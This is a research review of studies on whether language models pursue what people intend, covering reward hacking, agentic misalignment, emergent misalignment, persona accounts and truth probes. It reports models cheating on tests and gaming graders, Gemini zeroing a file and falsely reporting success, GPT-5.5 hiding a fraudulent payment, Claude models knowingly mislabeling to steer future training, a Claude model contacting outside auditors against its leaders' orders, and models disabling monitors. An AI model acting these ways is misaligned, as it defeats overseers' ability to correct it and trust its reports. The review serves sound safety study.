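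The two sides disagree about how useful a good judge of outcomes is. One reply compared consulting GPT-4 to dialing a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good. Such a call is also easy to specify, but nobody thinks it solves alignment. A defender of Barnett's view objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system making the decision.

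That makes the judge more practical, but a powerful optimizer would also search for outcomes that the judge rates too highly. The chess networks rarely made illegal moves until an opponent searched for their weaknesses. A model that answers ordinary ethical questions reasonably might likewise judge badly under a similar search.

Another commenter suggested asking how complicated a goal is for a system that already has a good model of the world. Let $K(g \mid W)$ be the number of bits needed to specify goal $g$ given world model $W$. If a learner prefers simple goals, one can give each goal that fits the training data a weight of

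$$2^{-K(g \mid W)}$$

A good model of people makes the goal "what the user intends" easy to specify, but it also makes rival goals that refer to people easy to specify, such as "what the rater will approve". Suppose each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves its weight. If the intended goal takes 12 bits and the approval goal takes 9, the approval goal has eight times the weight. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real network, and networks may not be biased toward simple goals in this way.

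Some commenters doubted the sharp distinction between predicting preferences and having them. One asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences. Language models don't contain a separate $U$ that an engineer could read, so the formula may describe them poorly. Vojta Kovařík went further and wrote that current models do care about our preferences. He considered it an open question whether more powerful models will still do so in new situations or under much greater pressure to achieve results.

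Barnett is right that a model that understands ordinary requests avoids the failure in the broom story. But the CoinRun failure didn't depend on ignorance, so a better understanding of people doesn't rule it out.

### Cheating against instructions

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported how often models cheated on programming tasks when it changed the wording of the request. Rogero reprints the results of one such comparison:

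| Addition to the request | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| An instruction to stick to methods that the designer of the task probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| The same request with the term "reward hack" in place of "cheat" | 70% |
| An explanation that the work will support Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

Cheating remained common in every row, and the differences between these rates don't support strong conclusions. An unclear request might explain the first row, but the prompts in the other four included instructions to avoid cheating or shortcuts, or to use only the intended methods. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* found something similar with adapted versions of several such tests. OpenAI's o3 cheated most, often when its instructions prohibited it.

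Models sometimes state in their written reasoning that they plan to get around a test. During training, one OpenAI model wrote of a checking function, "We can circumvent verify to always return true." But in a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, models gave a written rationale in 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model can therefore recognize that it is getting around a test without describing this as going against anyone's wishes.

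Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research tested the conflict more directly, according to Rogero. They fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what users and developers prefer and about what the grading program rewards, then examined cases where the two conflicted. The model strongly favored the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed.

One would expect this if training had rewarded successful cheating. Each time an exploit raises the score, training makes similar behavior more likely, whether or not the model represents what the programmer wanted. The cheating is therefore good evidence that knowledge of the programmer's intent doesn't override what training rewards. It is weaker evidence that models have lasting goals of their own, because a habit of satisfying tests would produce the same behavior.

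The behavior hasn't disappeared as models have improved. In June 2026 the company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63 percent of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known answer instead of deriving one. In July, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to find answers to tests they had been assigned. Rogero cites some surveys in which better models cheat more often and others in which they cheat less.

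### Inferring values from choices

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is a test for language models that works much like CoinRun. For example, a patient might always choose doctors who explain the treatment options, and those doctors might all happen to practice family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient values being informed or that the patient likes family doctors, since both explanations fit every choice.

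The benchmark first pairs a value with a superficial feature. For example, a user repeatedly picks an AI system that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that emphasizes justice and uses informal language. The test then swaps the styles, and the model has to predict whether the user will pick the informal system that avoids harm or the formal one that emphasizes justice.

Nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, chose based on the value only 30 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Showing the models more examples didn't help, because every example supported both explanations equally.

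Neither answer is illogical, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting by value isn't always reasonable. So they also tried telling the models to go by the user's underlying values rather than shallow preferences. This raised the rate of value-based predictions only to 33 percent. Asking for a short rationale lowered it to 25 percent, perhaps because the rationales often mentioned the superficial features.

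The models did much better when the researchers told them which of two values the user preferred. They then picked the matching option 95.3 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for people. They had difficulty inferring the value from choices, which is a failure to represent the intention. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model would act on a value it had identified.

The result does count against one of Barnett's premises, that GPT-4 is "already pretty good at extracting preferences from human data". A model may recognize a value when someone names it and still fail to infer it from their behavior. But the benchmark is a deliberate worst case, because a value and a style rarely match perfectly in real life. The models tested are also old by now.

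### Which goals models choose for themselves

Another way to study disposition is to let a model pick its own goal. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) adapted a game in which players brew potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions, then tried to guess its recipe of two or four ingredients. Some recipes contained clues to others. Players earned nothing extra for learning more recipes and didn't know they would later be tested on all six.

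The 175 human players gradually explored the potions and learned to make them, each in their own way. Five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each played the game 50 times. Most either found one recipe and kept using it or performed surprisingly poorly, and runs of the same model were much alike. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as if they were the university students in the original study, helped only a little. The conclusions also held when GPT-5.4 played the original game on a screen.

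Repeating a recipe that works is sensible if the aim is to brew potions, so the models didn't necessarily misunderstand their task. But learning from a great deal of writing by and about curious people didn't make them choose as the human players did. This difference would matter if researchers relied on such models to decide which questions are interesting.

### Missing the harm or seeing it

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models from six companies in simulated jobs and looked for serious failures. For each failure, they asked whether the model had missed the problem or had noticed it and gone ahead anyway. They judged this by reading the model's reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its decision, and by comparing the run with others from the same scenario.

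In one scenario, a founder named Marcus is closing his company and has moved $35,000 to his own account. GPT-5.5 sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved. When an investor questioned the figure, the model drafted a reply that left out the $35,000 payment. It then removed the payment from a spreadsheet at Marcus's request. It never mentioned fraud, but it refused to rewrite the board minutes to suggest that the directors had approved the payment.

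In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 recognized the problem and refused to send the notice. In a third run, it warned the investors from Marcus's laptop after he had told it to stop. The model was able to recognize the fraud, so it may have failed to apply what it knew when it complied in the first run. But the fact that it didn't mention the fraud in that run doesn't prove this, because a model can recognize something without writing it down.

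In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged an experiment even though it knew what the research team wanted. The team, which was fictional, planned to remove some of another model's representations of its own inner states. Gemini objected, and the project leader overruled it. Gemini then replaced a file with zeros, so that the training run finished normally but removed nothing, and reported success. When asked directly, it admitted, "I actively hid my actions to avoid detection."

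Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Of the eleven other models, only Kimi K2.6 hid a change, and it did so in one run. Many of the others stopped or altered the experiment but told the team.

The clearest experiment used one-step labeling tasks. A model read a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for instance to help with mass surveillance. It then had to label Claude "compliant" or "non-compliant" with the instruction. The correct label was always "non-compliant", but the researchers varied what they said would happen to it. The table shows how often two Claude models gave the wrong label:

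| Condition | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct label will train future models not to refuse | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| The wrong label will train future models not to refuse | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| As in the first row, with a stricter definition of compliance | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| As in the first row, with an option to decline | 4.4% | 16.7% |

The first two rows used the same transcripts, so the stated consequence must have caused most of the difference. Some of the reasoning shows this explicitly. For example, Mythos Preview wrote that "a literal answer would be NON-COMPLIANT" and then gave the other label because of its effect on training.

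Ambiguity was still part of the cause. Some models argued that refusing a harmful request complies with a higher instruction, and the stricter definition removed most of the errors. But even with an option to decline, the models sometimes knowingly gave the wrong label. Models from other companies gave knowingly wrong labels much less often under the first condition. This doesn't show that they are more reliable in general, because the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

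The models in these cases showed some concern for human values, and many people would share their objection to mass surveillance. But they neither respected the decisions of the people they worked for nor refused openly. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 believed that its fictional employer was publishing a false safety result. After the company's leaders told it to drop the matter, it tried to email outside auditors. When the system blocked the email, the model gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a public question.

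One commenter who replied to Barnett argued that a superintelligence shouldn't be governed by a language model's picture of human morality. The commenter proposed instilling traits such as corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, and claimed that ordinary human values don't include them. Another commenter answered that people write about such traits, so models can learn the concepts. But the labeling results suggest that a model can know its developers want honest labels and still give more weight to a moral value it learned from the developers or from human text.

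### Ordinary helpfulness and suspected tests

Language models usually do roughly what people ask, and any account of their dispositions has to explain this too. Even in scenarios designed to cause misbehavior, many runs contained none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never tampered with Marcus's records in 20 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so once. Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so their rates are weak evidence of how often such failures happen in normal use. The research organization Transluce found that models in real coding sessions often overstated their success or weakened checks on their work, but it classed nearly 2 percent of the sessions as severe.

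Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, looked for subtler departures from users' wishes. All five models they tested had consistent preferences among entities a user might donate to. Without being told to act on these preferences, the models recommended donations in line with them and more often refused to recommend entities they liked less. But the researchers found no sign that the models worked harder on complex tasks when the tasks were for entities they preferred.

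Helpful behavior in ordinary use is evidence about a model's disposition, but most of it comes from cases where pleasing the user and doing what the user intends lead to the same action. Similarly, the CoinRun network appeared to pursue the coin as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level.

Researchers who try to separate understanding what people want from pursuing it create unusual situations, which a model may suspect are tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that the scenario might be a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so stated suspicion made little difference, though these numbers are small. Suspicion can also make a model look better than it is. When Anthropic suppressed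 Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, the model's blackmail rate in an older scenario rose from zero to about 7 percent.

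## How do characters learned from human text shape a model's goals?

Some of a model's dispositions may come from the characters in its training text, who include honest and corrupt doctors, blackmailers, and computers that turn on their makers. A model that has learned to predict how these characters pursue their goals may keep some of those goals after post-training turns it into an assistant.

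### One network, many characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how characters learned from human text could shape a model's goals. During pretraining, a network learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems from films. Post-training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Its traits largely determine what the finished system does. On this view, asking what Claude wants is like asking what Hamlet wants, because both questions are about a character rather than the actor playing it.

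Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, credit the idea to the pseudonymous writer Janus, whose 2022 essay "Simulators" described language models as simulators of characters, and to Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who described chatbots as role-playing in 2023.

Assistants sometimes behave like characters from their training text. Claude writes of "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, up to a mention of its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", the standard goal of runaway AIs in thought experiments. Anthropic's post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. But the test shows only where the model found the content of the goal,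 because the researchers had already written that it had a secret one.

The evidence from inside models is stronger. A 2025 study by Lu and colleagues found a direction in activations that tracks how much a model is behaving as an assistant. Characters who are helpful human professionals fall near the assistant end. The same direction exists before post-training, and steering a finished model away from the assistant end can make it stop describing itself as an AI. The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 apply to both fictional characters and the assistant. Post-training adds some features, but in one study these made up less than 1 percent of the total. Marks and colleagues warn that features reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

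Some model behavior doesn't resemble that of any character. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, answered that 3 + 5 = 8 is incorrect just after confirming it in its reasoning. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to a network that simulates its character poorly. That may be right, but if any odd behavior can be explained this way, the account is hard to refute from behavior alone.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

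In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and advocated enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the request presented the insecure code as educational.

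*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in four smaller models with public parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked it eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Another language model graded the answers. Between 17 and 35 percent were coherent and misaligned, compared with less than 0.5 percent after fine-tuning on good advice from the same fields. The change was broad, but most answers weren't malicious.

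In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the effect by training models on wrong answers in eight other subjects. After training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. The researchers also produced the effect by using reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it contains far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues infer that the model already had some representation of broadly bad behavior, which a small signal could activate.

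### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Few developers would deliberately train a model on sabotaged code, but many reward cheating by accident. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in reinforcement learning environments also misbehaved in other ways. Among other things, they tested whether a model would try to disable the software that monitors it or frame a colleague to gain more power over company resources. Misconduct spread less when the training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting.

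Wang and colleagues got a milder result when they trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks. The model became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but they didn't classify it as broadly misaligned. They reserved that label for malicious intent and for promoting illegal or unethical acts, so the difference between the two findings is smaller than it seems.

### What kind of character would do this?

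To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give this answer to this request. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. In the strictest version of this idea, fine-tuning works like Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

Here $c$ is a character, $x$ the request and $y$ the answer. Suppose the network starts with a 1 percent probability that the Assistant is malicious and a 99 percent probability that it is honest. A malicious programmer hides a flaw in half of its programs, while an honest one adds one by mistake in 1 percent. One flawed program then raises the probability of malice to 34 percent, and a second raises it to 96 percent. But if the user asked for a flawed program, both characters would be equally likely to write one, and the probability would stay at 1 percent.

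This explains why the reason for the request mattered in Betley's experiment, even though the code was insecure either way. It also explains inoculation prompting, which Marks and colleagues illustrate with the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong, and the experiments support this view. By that calculation, 6,000 flawed programs would make malice certain, yet fine-tuned models still give many harmless answers. Wang and colleagues also found that 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Under Bayes' rule, 200 pieces of weak evidence shouldn't outweigh 6,000 pieces of strong evidence. Fine-tuning may still move a model from one character toward another, but the shift doesn't follow Bayes' rule.

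The account also doesn't specify which character the network will infer. Insecure code could come from a careless programmer as well as a malicious one, but a model that became only careless wouldn't recommend robbing banks.

Cheating has a simpler explanation that doesn't involve characters. Reinforcement learning may strengthen a general habit of defeating whatever checks the model's work, and that habit would naturally extend to disabling a monitor. Framing a colleague is harder to explain this way. The habit could also depend on context, so that a model trained with permission to cheat learns to cheat only when it has permission. This would explain inoculation prompting without any inference about character.

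There is some evidence that misalignment depends on context. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmful data under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Some of the misalignment returned when they later gave the model instructions with a similar meaning. The inoculation had therefore confined part of the bad behavior to certain prompts instead of preventing the model from learning it. This is consistent with both accounts, because an instruction to be evil also tells the network which character to play.

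### Looking for the villain

If fine-tuning selects a bad character, that character should be detectable in the model's activations. Wang and colleagues split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers. One, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Steering the original model toward this feature made it misaligned, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed their misbehavior. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some o3-mini models that had been rewarded for wrong answers.

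Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering toward a feature that responds to attempts to make an assistant "evil" produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, nearly twice the highest rate from fine-tuning. They also steered three of the models toward randomly chosen features that fine-tuning had shifted, and this almost never produced misaligned answers. But only about a fifth of the features they had selected as promising did so, and how much fine-tuning shifted a feature didn't predict its effect.

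They then searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the effective features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on these documents didn't reliably make it misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content did once a language model had rewritten it as requests and answers.

This is less damaging to the persona account than it may seem. A cruel answer in the Assistant's own voice is evidence that the Assistant is a villain, but a novel with a villain in it is not. Documents about the Assistant can also change it. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing this. However, Vetter and colleagues point out that the wording typical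 of language models might matter as much as the question-and-answer form, and their experiment doesn't separate the two.

### A weakened assistant

A rival account holds that fine-tuning damages the good character without installing a bad one. One version, supported by the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's safety training. Wang and colleagues' results suggest this isn't the full explanation. They repeated their experiments with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training to refuse harmful requests. It wasn't broadly misaligned at first, but fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

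Tagade and colleagues propose that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's sense of who it is. They asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" a hundred times each, and most gave many different answers, often without the model's real name or developer. They also showed each model two summaries of a news article and asked which one it had written. After harmful fine-tuning, nearly all did little better than chance.

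To test whether this affects behavior, they trained models on 2,000 such pairs. In GPT-4.1, this self-recognition training reversed misalignment caused by earlier fine-tuning on unpopular tastes in art, lowering average misalignment across four tests from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08. Training on correct medical advice, correct financial advice or general knowledge worked about as well, so the reversal doesn't depend on restoring the model's identity.

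The difference was clearer when the extra training came before the harmful fine-tuning, as prevention. Only self-recognition training then improved all four of GPT-4.1's scores. Results varied for the other two models, and training on correct medical advice once worked better, but self-recognition training never made misalignment substantially worse, as training on correct financial and medical advice sometimes did.

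In the opposite experiment, Tagade and colleagues labeled the summaries at random, which made the two open models more misaligned. They take this as evidence that a confused identity contributes to misalignment. But about half of the random labels were wrong, so the models were also being trained to give false answers, and training on false answers in many subjects causes emergent misalignment by itself.

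The original insecure code also fits this account poorly, because GPT-4.1 still described itself consistently after training on it, though it could no longer recognize its own summaries. But the art experiment fits poorly with the idea of a coherent villain, since liking unpopular music or paintings is weak evidence of malice. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a model that has lost its usual character may drift toward whichever others its training text makes likely, and some of these are villains.

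### Teaching reasons as well as actions

If models learn how to behave from characters in text, developers could train them on better characters. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this after Claude 4 models blackmailed people in fictional scenarios. They concluded that the blackmail came from a gap in post-training, not from rewards for blackmail. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, so they concluded that when the model had to act on its own, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

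The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which an assistant resists temptations much like those in three tests of whether a model will blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows the average rate of misconduct on the three tests.

| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | none | 22% |
| The assistant resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
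| The same, with more explanation of its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of such explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| The assistant advises users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule, and the assistant gave careful advice. The assistant never faced a temptation itself, so the model couldn't just have memorized what to do in the tests. This model also did best on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Misconduct was 19 percent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

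In other experiments, training on both documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

Training on the temptations themselves generalized poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Even the better methods left a gap between what models said Claude believes and what they said they believe themselves. Kutasov and colleagues also don't think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating.

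The documents a model is trained on can influence what it learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing different specifications of their intended behavior, then gave them all the same alignment training. The models adopted different values depending on which specification their documents discussed. The alignment examples, like CoinRun's training levels, were consistent with more than one interpretation, but here the documents helped determine which values the models learned.

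OpenAI had less success with stories. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose to behave well, and another copy on documents in which AIs behave badly. Both copies then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training. The stories about good behavior still helped on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. In more realistic chats and tasks, the two copies mostly performed alike, and the copy trained on bad behavior sometimes did better.

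The exception was the blackmail test, on which both copies did better than a model without any such documents, and the stories about well-behaved AIs helped more. So OpenAI's results conflict less with Anthropic's on blackmail, which both companies measured, than on behavior in general. The companies also used different documents. OpenAI's were about AIs facing similar choices, while many of Anthropic's described Claude's own character and reasons. If the persona account is right, documents about Claude should affect the Assistant more, but no experiment has compared the two kinds under the same conditions.

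Misconduct has also occurred outside such tests. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. He argues that researchers increasingly need to look inside models to explain such behavior and to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. The low rates in *Teaching Claude Why* are therefore only weak evidence that Claude now acts in character in every situation, though they are still good evidence that explanations work better than examples alone.

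### Goals outside the Assistant

Even a perfectly good character would guarantee good behavior only if all the system's goals belonged to that character. Marks and colleagues leave open whether they do. The possibilities range from a network that is like an alien creature, playing the Assistant for its own reasons and able to stop, to one that is like an operating system, running the character without any goals of its own.

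They also describe a case in between, in which developers reward a system for keeping users engaged. The network might learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention. No character would have the goal of keeping the user engaged, but the system as a whole would act as if it had that goal.

One experiment suggests that preferences can extend beyond the Assistant's own words. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt in which a coin flip would decide its task. Heads meant a probability problem, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The prompt ended just before the user announced the result, so the model had to continue the user's text. It gave "heads" a probability of 88 percent and "tails" 1 percent. The model still favored the better task when the researchers varied the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, while the pretrained version gave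 both sides about equal odds. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have affected its predictions about other people.

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior without human characters, since networks have learned to play superhuman chess without any human games. Marks and colleagues still expect language models to rely on characters, because pretraining has already taught them many ways of pursuing goals, and reusing these is easier than learning new ones from scratch. They think this could change as developers use more reinforcement learning, especially for tasks unlike anything a person does, such as running hundreds of factories directly. They saw no sign that their account had become less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

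Cheating on tests would be a good place to look for a goal that doesn't belong to the Assistant character. A model that cheats might be playing a character who games exams, or it might have a habit of seeking reward that belongs to no character. In the second case, it should keep exploiting a grader even while playing someone who would never cheat.

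## Can a model's knowledge and goals be read from its activations?

Training shapes a model's explanations as well as its behavior, so asking a model why it cheats on tests may not reveal the reason. Researchers would therefore like to read a model's knowledge and goals from its activations.

### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a high-security building that protects a diamond. A network predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions by the building's machinery. A search program then picks the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some actions might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake. To predict the video correctly, the network would probably have to represent the swap, but people watching the video would see what looks like a diamond.

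An obvious remedy is to train an extra part of the network, called the reporter, to answer questions about what is happening. Training could produce a direct translator, which reports what the network represents, or a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers to "Is the diamond still there?" would be:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
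|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | the diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | an empty stand | no | no |
| A thief swaps in a perfect fake | a diamond | no | yes |

People can label the first two cases reliably but not the third. On the first two, both reporters give the same answers, so they earn the same reward. If people make even one labeling mistake, the human simulator earns more reward because it copies the mistake.

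One way Christiano and colleagues considered favoring the direct translator was to penalize complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to imitate a person's way of reasoning about the video. But the translator becomes more complicated as the network's picture of the world grows, while the person's way of reasoning stays the same. For a large enough network, the human simulator could be the simpler of the two. They reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case where it fails, so their counterexamples show that training could produce the human simulator, not that it usually would.

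The network's concepts may also differ from ours. A person might think of the diamond as being in the building, in the thief's bag or out of the country, while the network represents what is at each point in space. The network's description is easy to translate into the person's, because one can find the diamond's position and check which place it is in. Christiano and colleagues worry more about networks whose concepts are neither more detailed nor more general versions of human ones. If nothing in the activations corresponds closely to a diamond, it is unclear what an honest reporter should look up.

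### An impossibility result

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their main example, an AI reads weather reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind, and its developers ask whether the sun was shining. Sunshine is latent for the developers, meaning they can't observe it directly and so can't base rewards on it.

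An answer is truthful if it matches the facts. It is honest if it is the value that the AI itself considers most likely. If $o$ is what the AI observes and $P_A$ gives the probabilities in its own model of the world, the answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest when

$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge P_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y}$$

A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report can be honest without being truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable and well-informed AI. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a promising way to train an honest AI.

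The next two theorems show how this can fail. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, then every AI that earns the highest possible reward gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may produce an AI that simulates the evaluator.

The second theorem applies to "indifferent" training, where, for all the developers know, training may produce any AI that behaves optimally in the training situations. True answers and the evaluator's answers are equally good in those situations, so training may produce an AI that gives either. CoinRun had the same problem when the coin was always at the end of the level.

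This proof relies mainly on the assumption of indifference, but real training has an inductive bias, which might favor honesty. The theorem also doesn't give a probability that training will go wrong. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the proof doesn't cover cases where their concepts differ.

The theorem shows that training based only on behavior cannot guarantee honesty if it is otherwise indifferent to whether a system is honest. It does not rule out methods that favor honest systems, such as feedback based on a model's activations, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work. Such feedback would need a reliable way to detect what a model believes.

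### Do truth probes work on new kinds of statement?

Researchers usually start by training a linear probe on a model's activations for simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Most of the results below use AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order.

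Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained such probes on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain statements ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards. Probes in the middle layers handled negation but did poorly on counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the activations contained information that the first probe did not detect. Some of the failures on harder arithmetic may instead reflect the models' inability to judge the equations, which Poulis and colleagues didn't test.

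A probe may also learn the wording of its training examples instead of their truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this with a classifier given only the words. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, the classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong. A published truth probe for Llama-2-13B failed in nearly the same way, getting only 7 percent of them right. The corresponding probe for the 70-billion-parameter version got 55 percent right.

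*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for different tasks mostly point in very different directions and transfer only when those directions are similar, which might suggest that models have no general representation of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reached a more moderate conclusion with Llama 3.3 70B. Its probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. It also found that the usual measure of similarity between directions is misleading because it gives equal weight to dimensions in which activations hardly vary. A measure that corrected for this explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the usual one.

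But the same probes scored only about 0.55 on flattery, where the model changed its answer to a science question after a user who claimed expertise preferred another one. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on all of them. Llama 3.3 therefore has a direction that covers these cases, but researchers found it only by including flattery in the training data, which they can't do for a kind of lie they haven't thought of.

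### Lies in character and lies from training

A model playing a flat-earther will deny that the Earth is round. It is unclear whether this is a lie, because the character believes the Earth is flat. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues count such answers as lies because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They tested eight earlier probes on answers from 15 characters, including a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist.

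On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer came with instructions to play a character, and every true one came with instructions to be a helpful assistant, so a probe could score well by detecting the instructions. When the researchers put true and false answers after the same character instructions, one probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44.

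A further test separated truth from instruction-following. The researchers told the model to give its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared the activations for "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with those for "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below 0.4 on this test, so they mostly tracked whether the model was following instructions. The eighth scored 0.96 but failed other tests completely.

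Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples that included instructions to answer incorrectly. It scored 0.98 on the characters even when the instructions were the same. Better training data can therefore fix known problems, but others probably remain. On Gemma 4, one older probe passed all three of the researchers' tests for misleading cues but scored only 0.17 on the characters.

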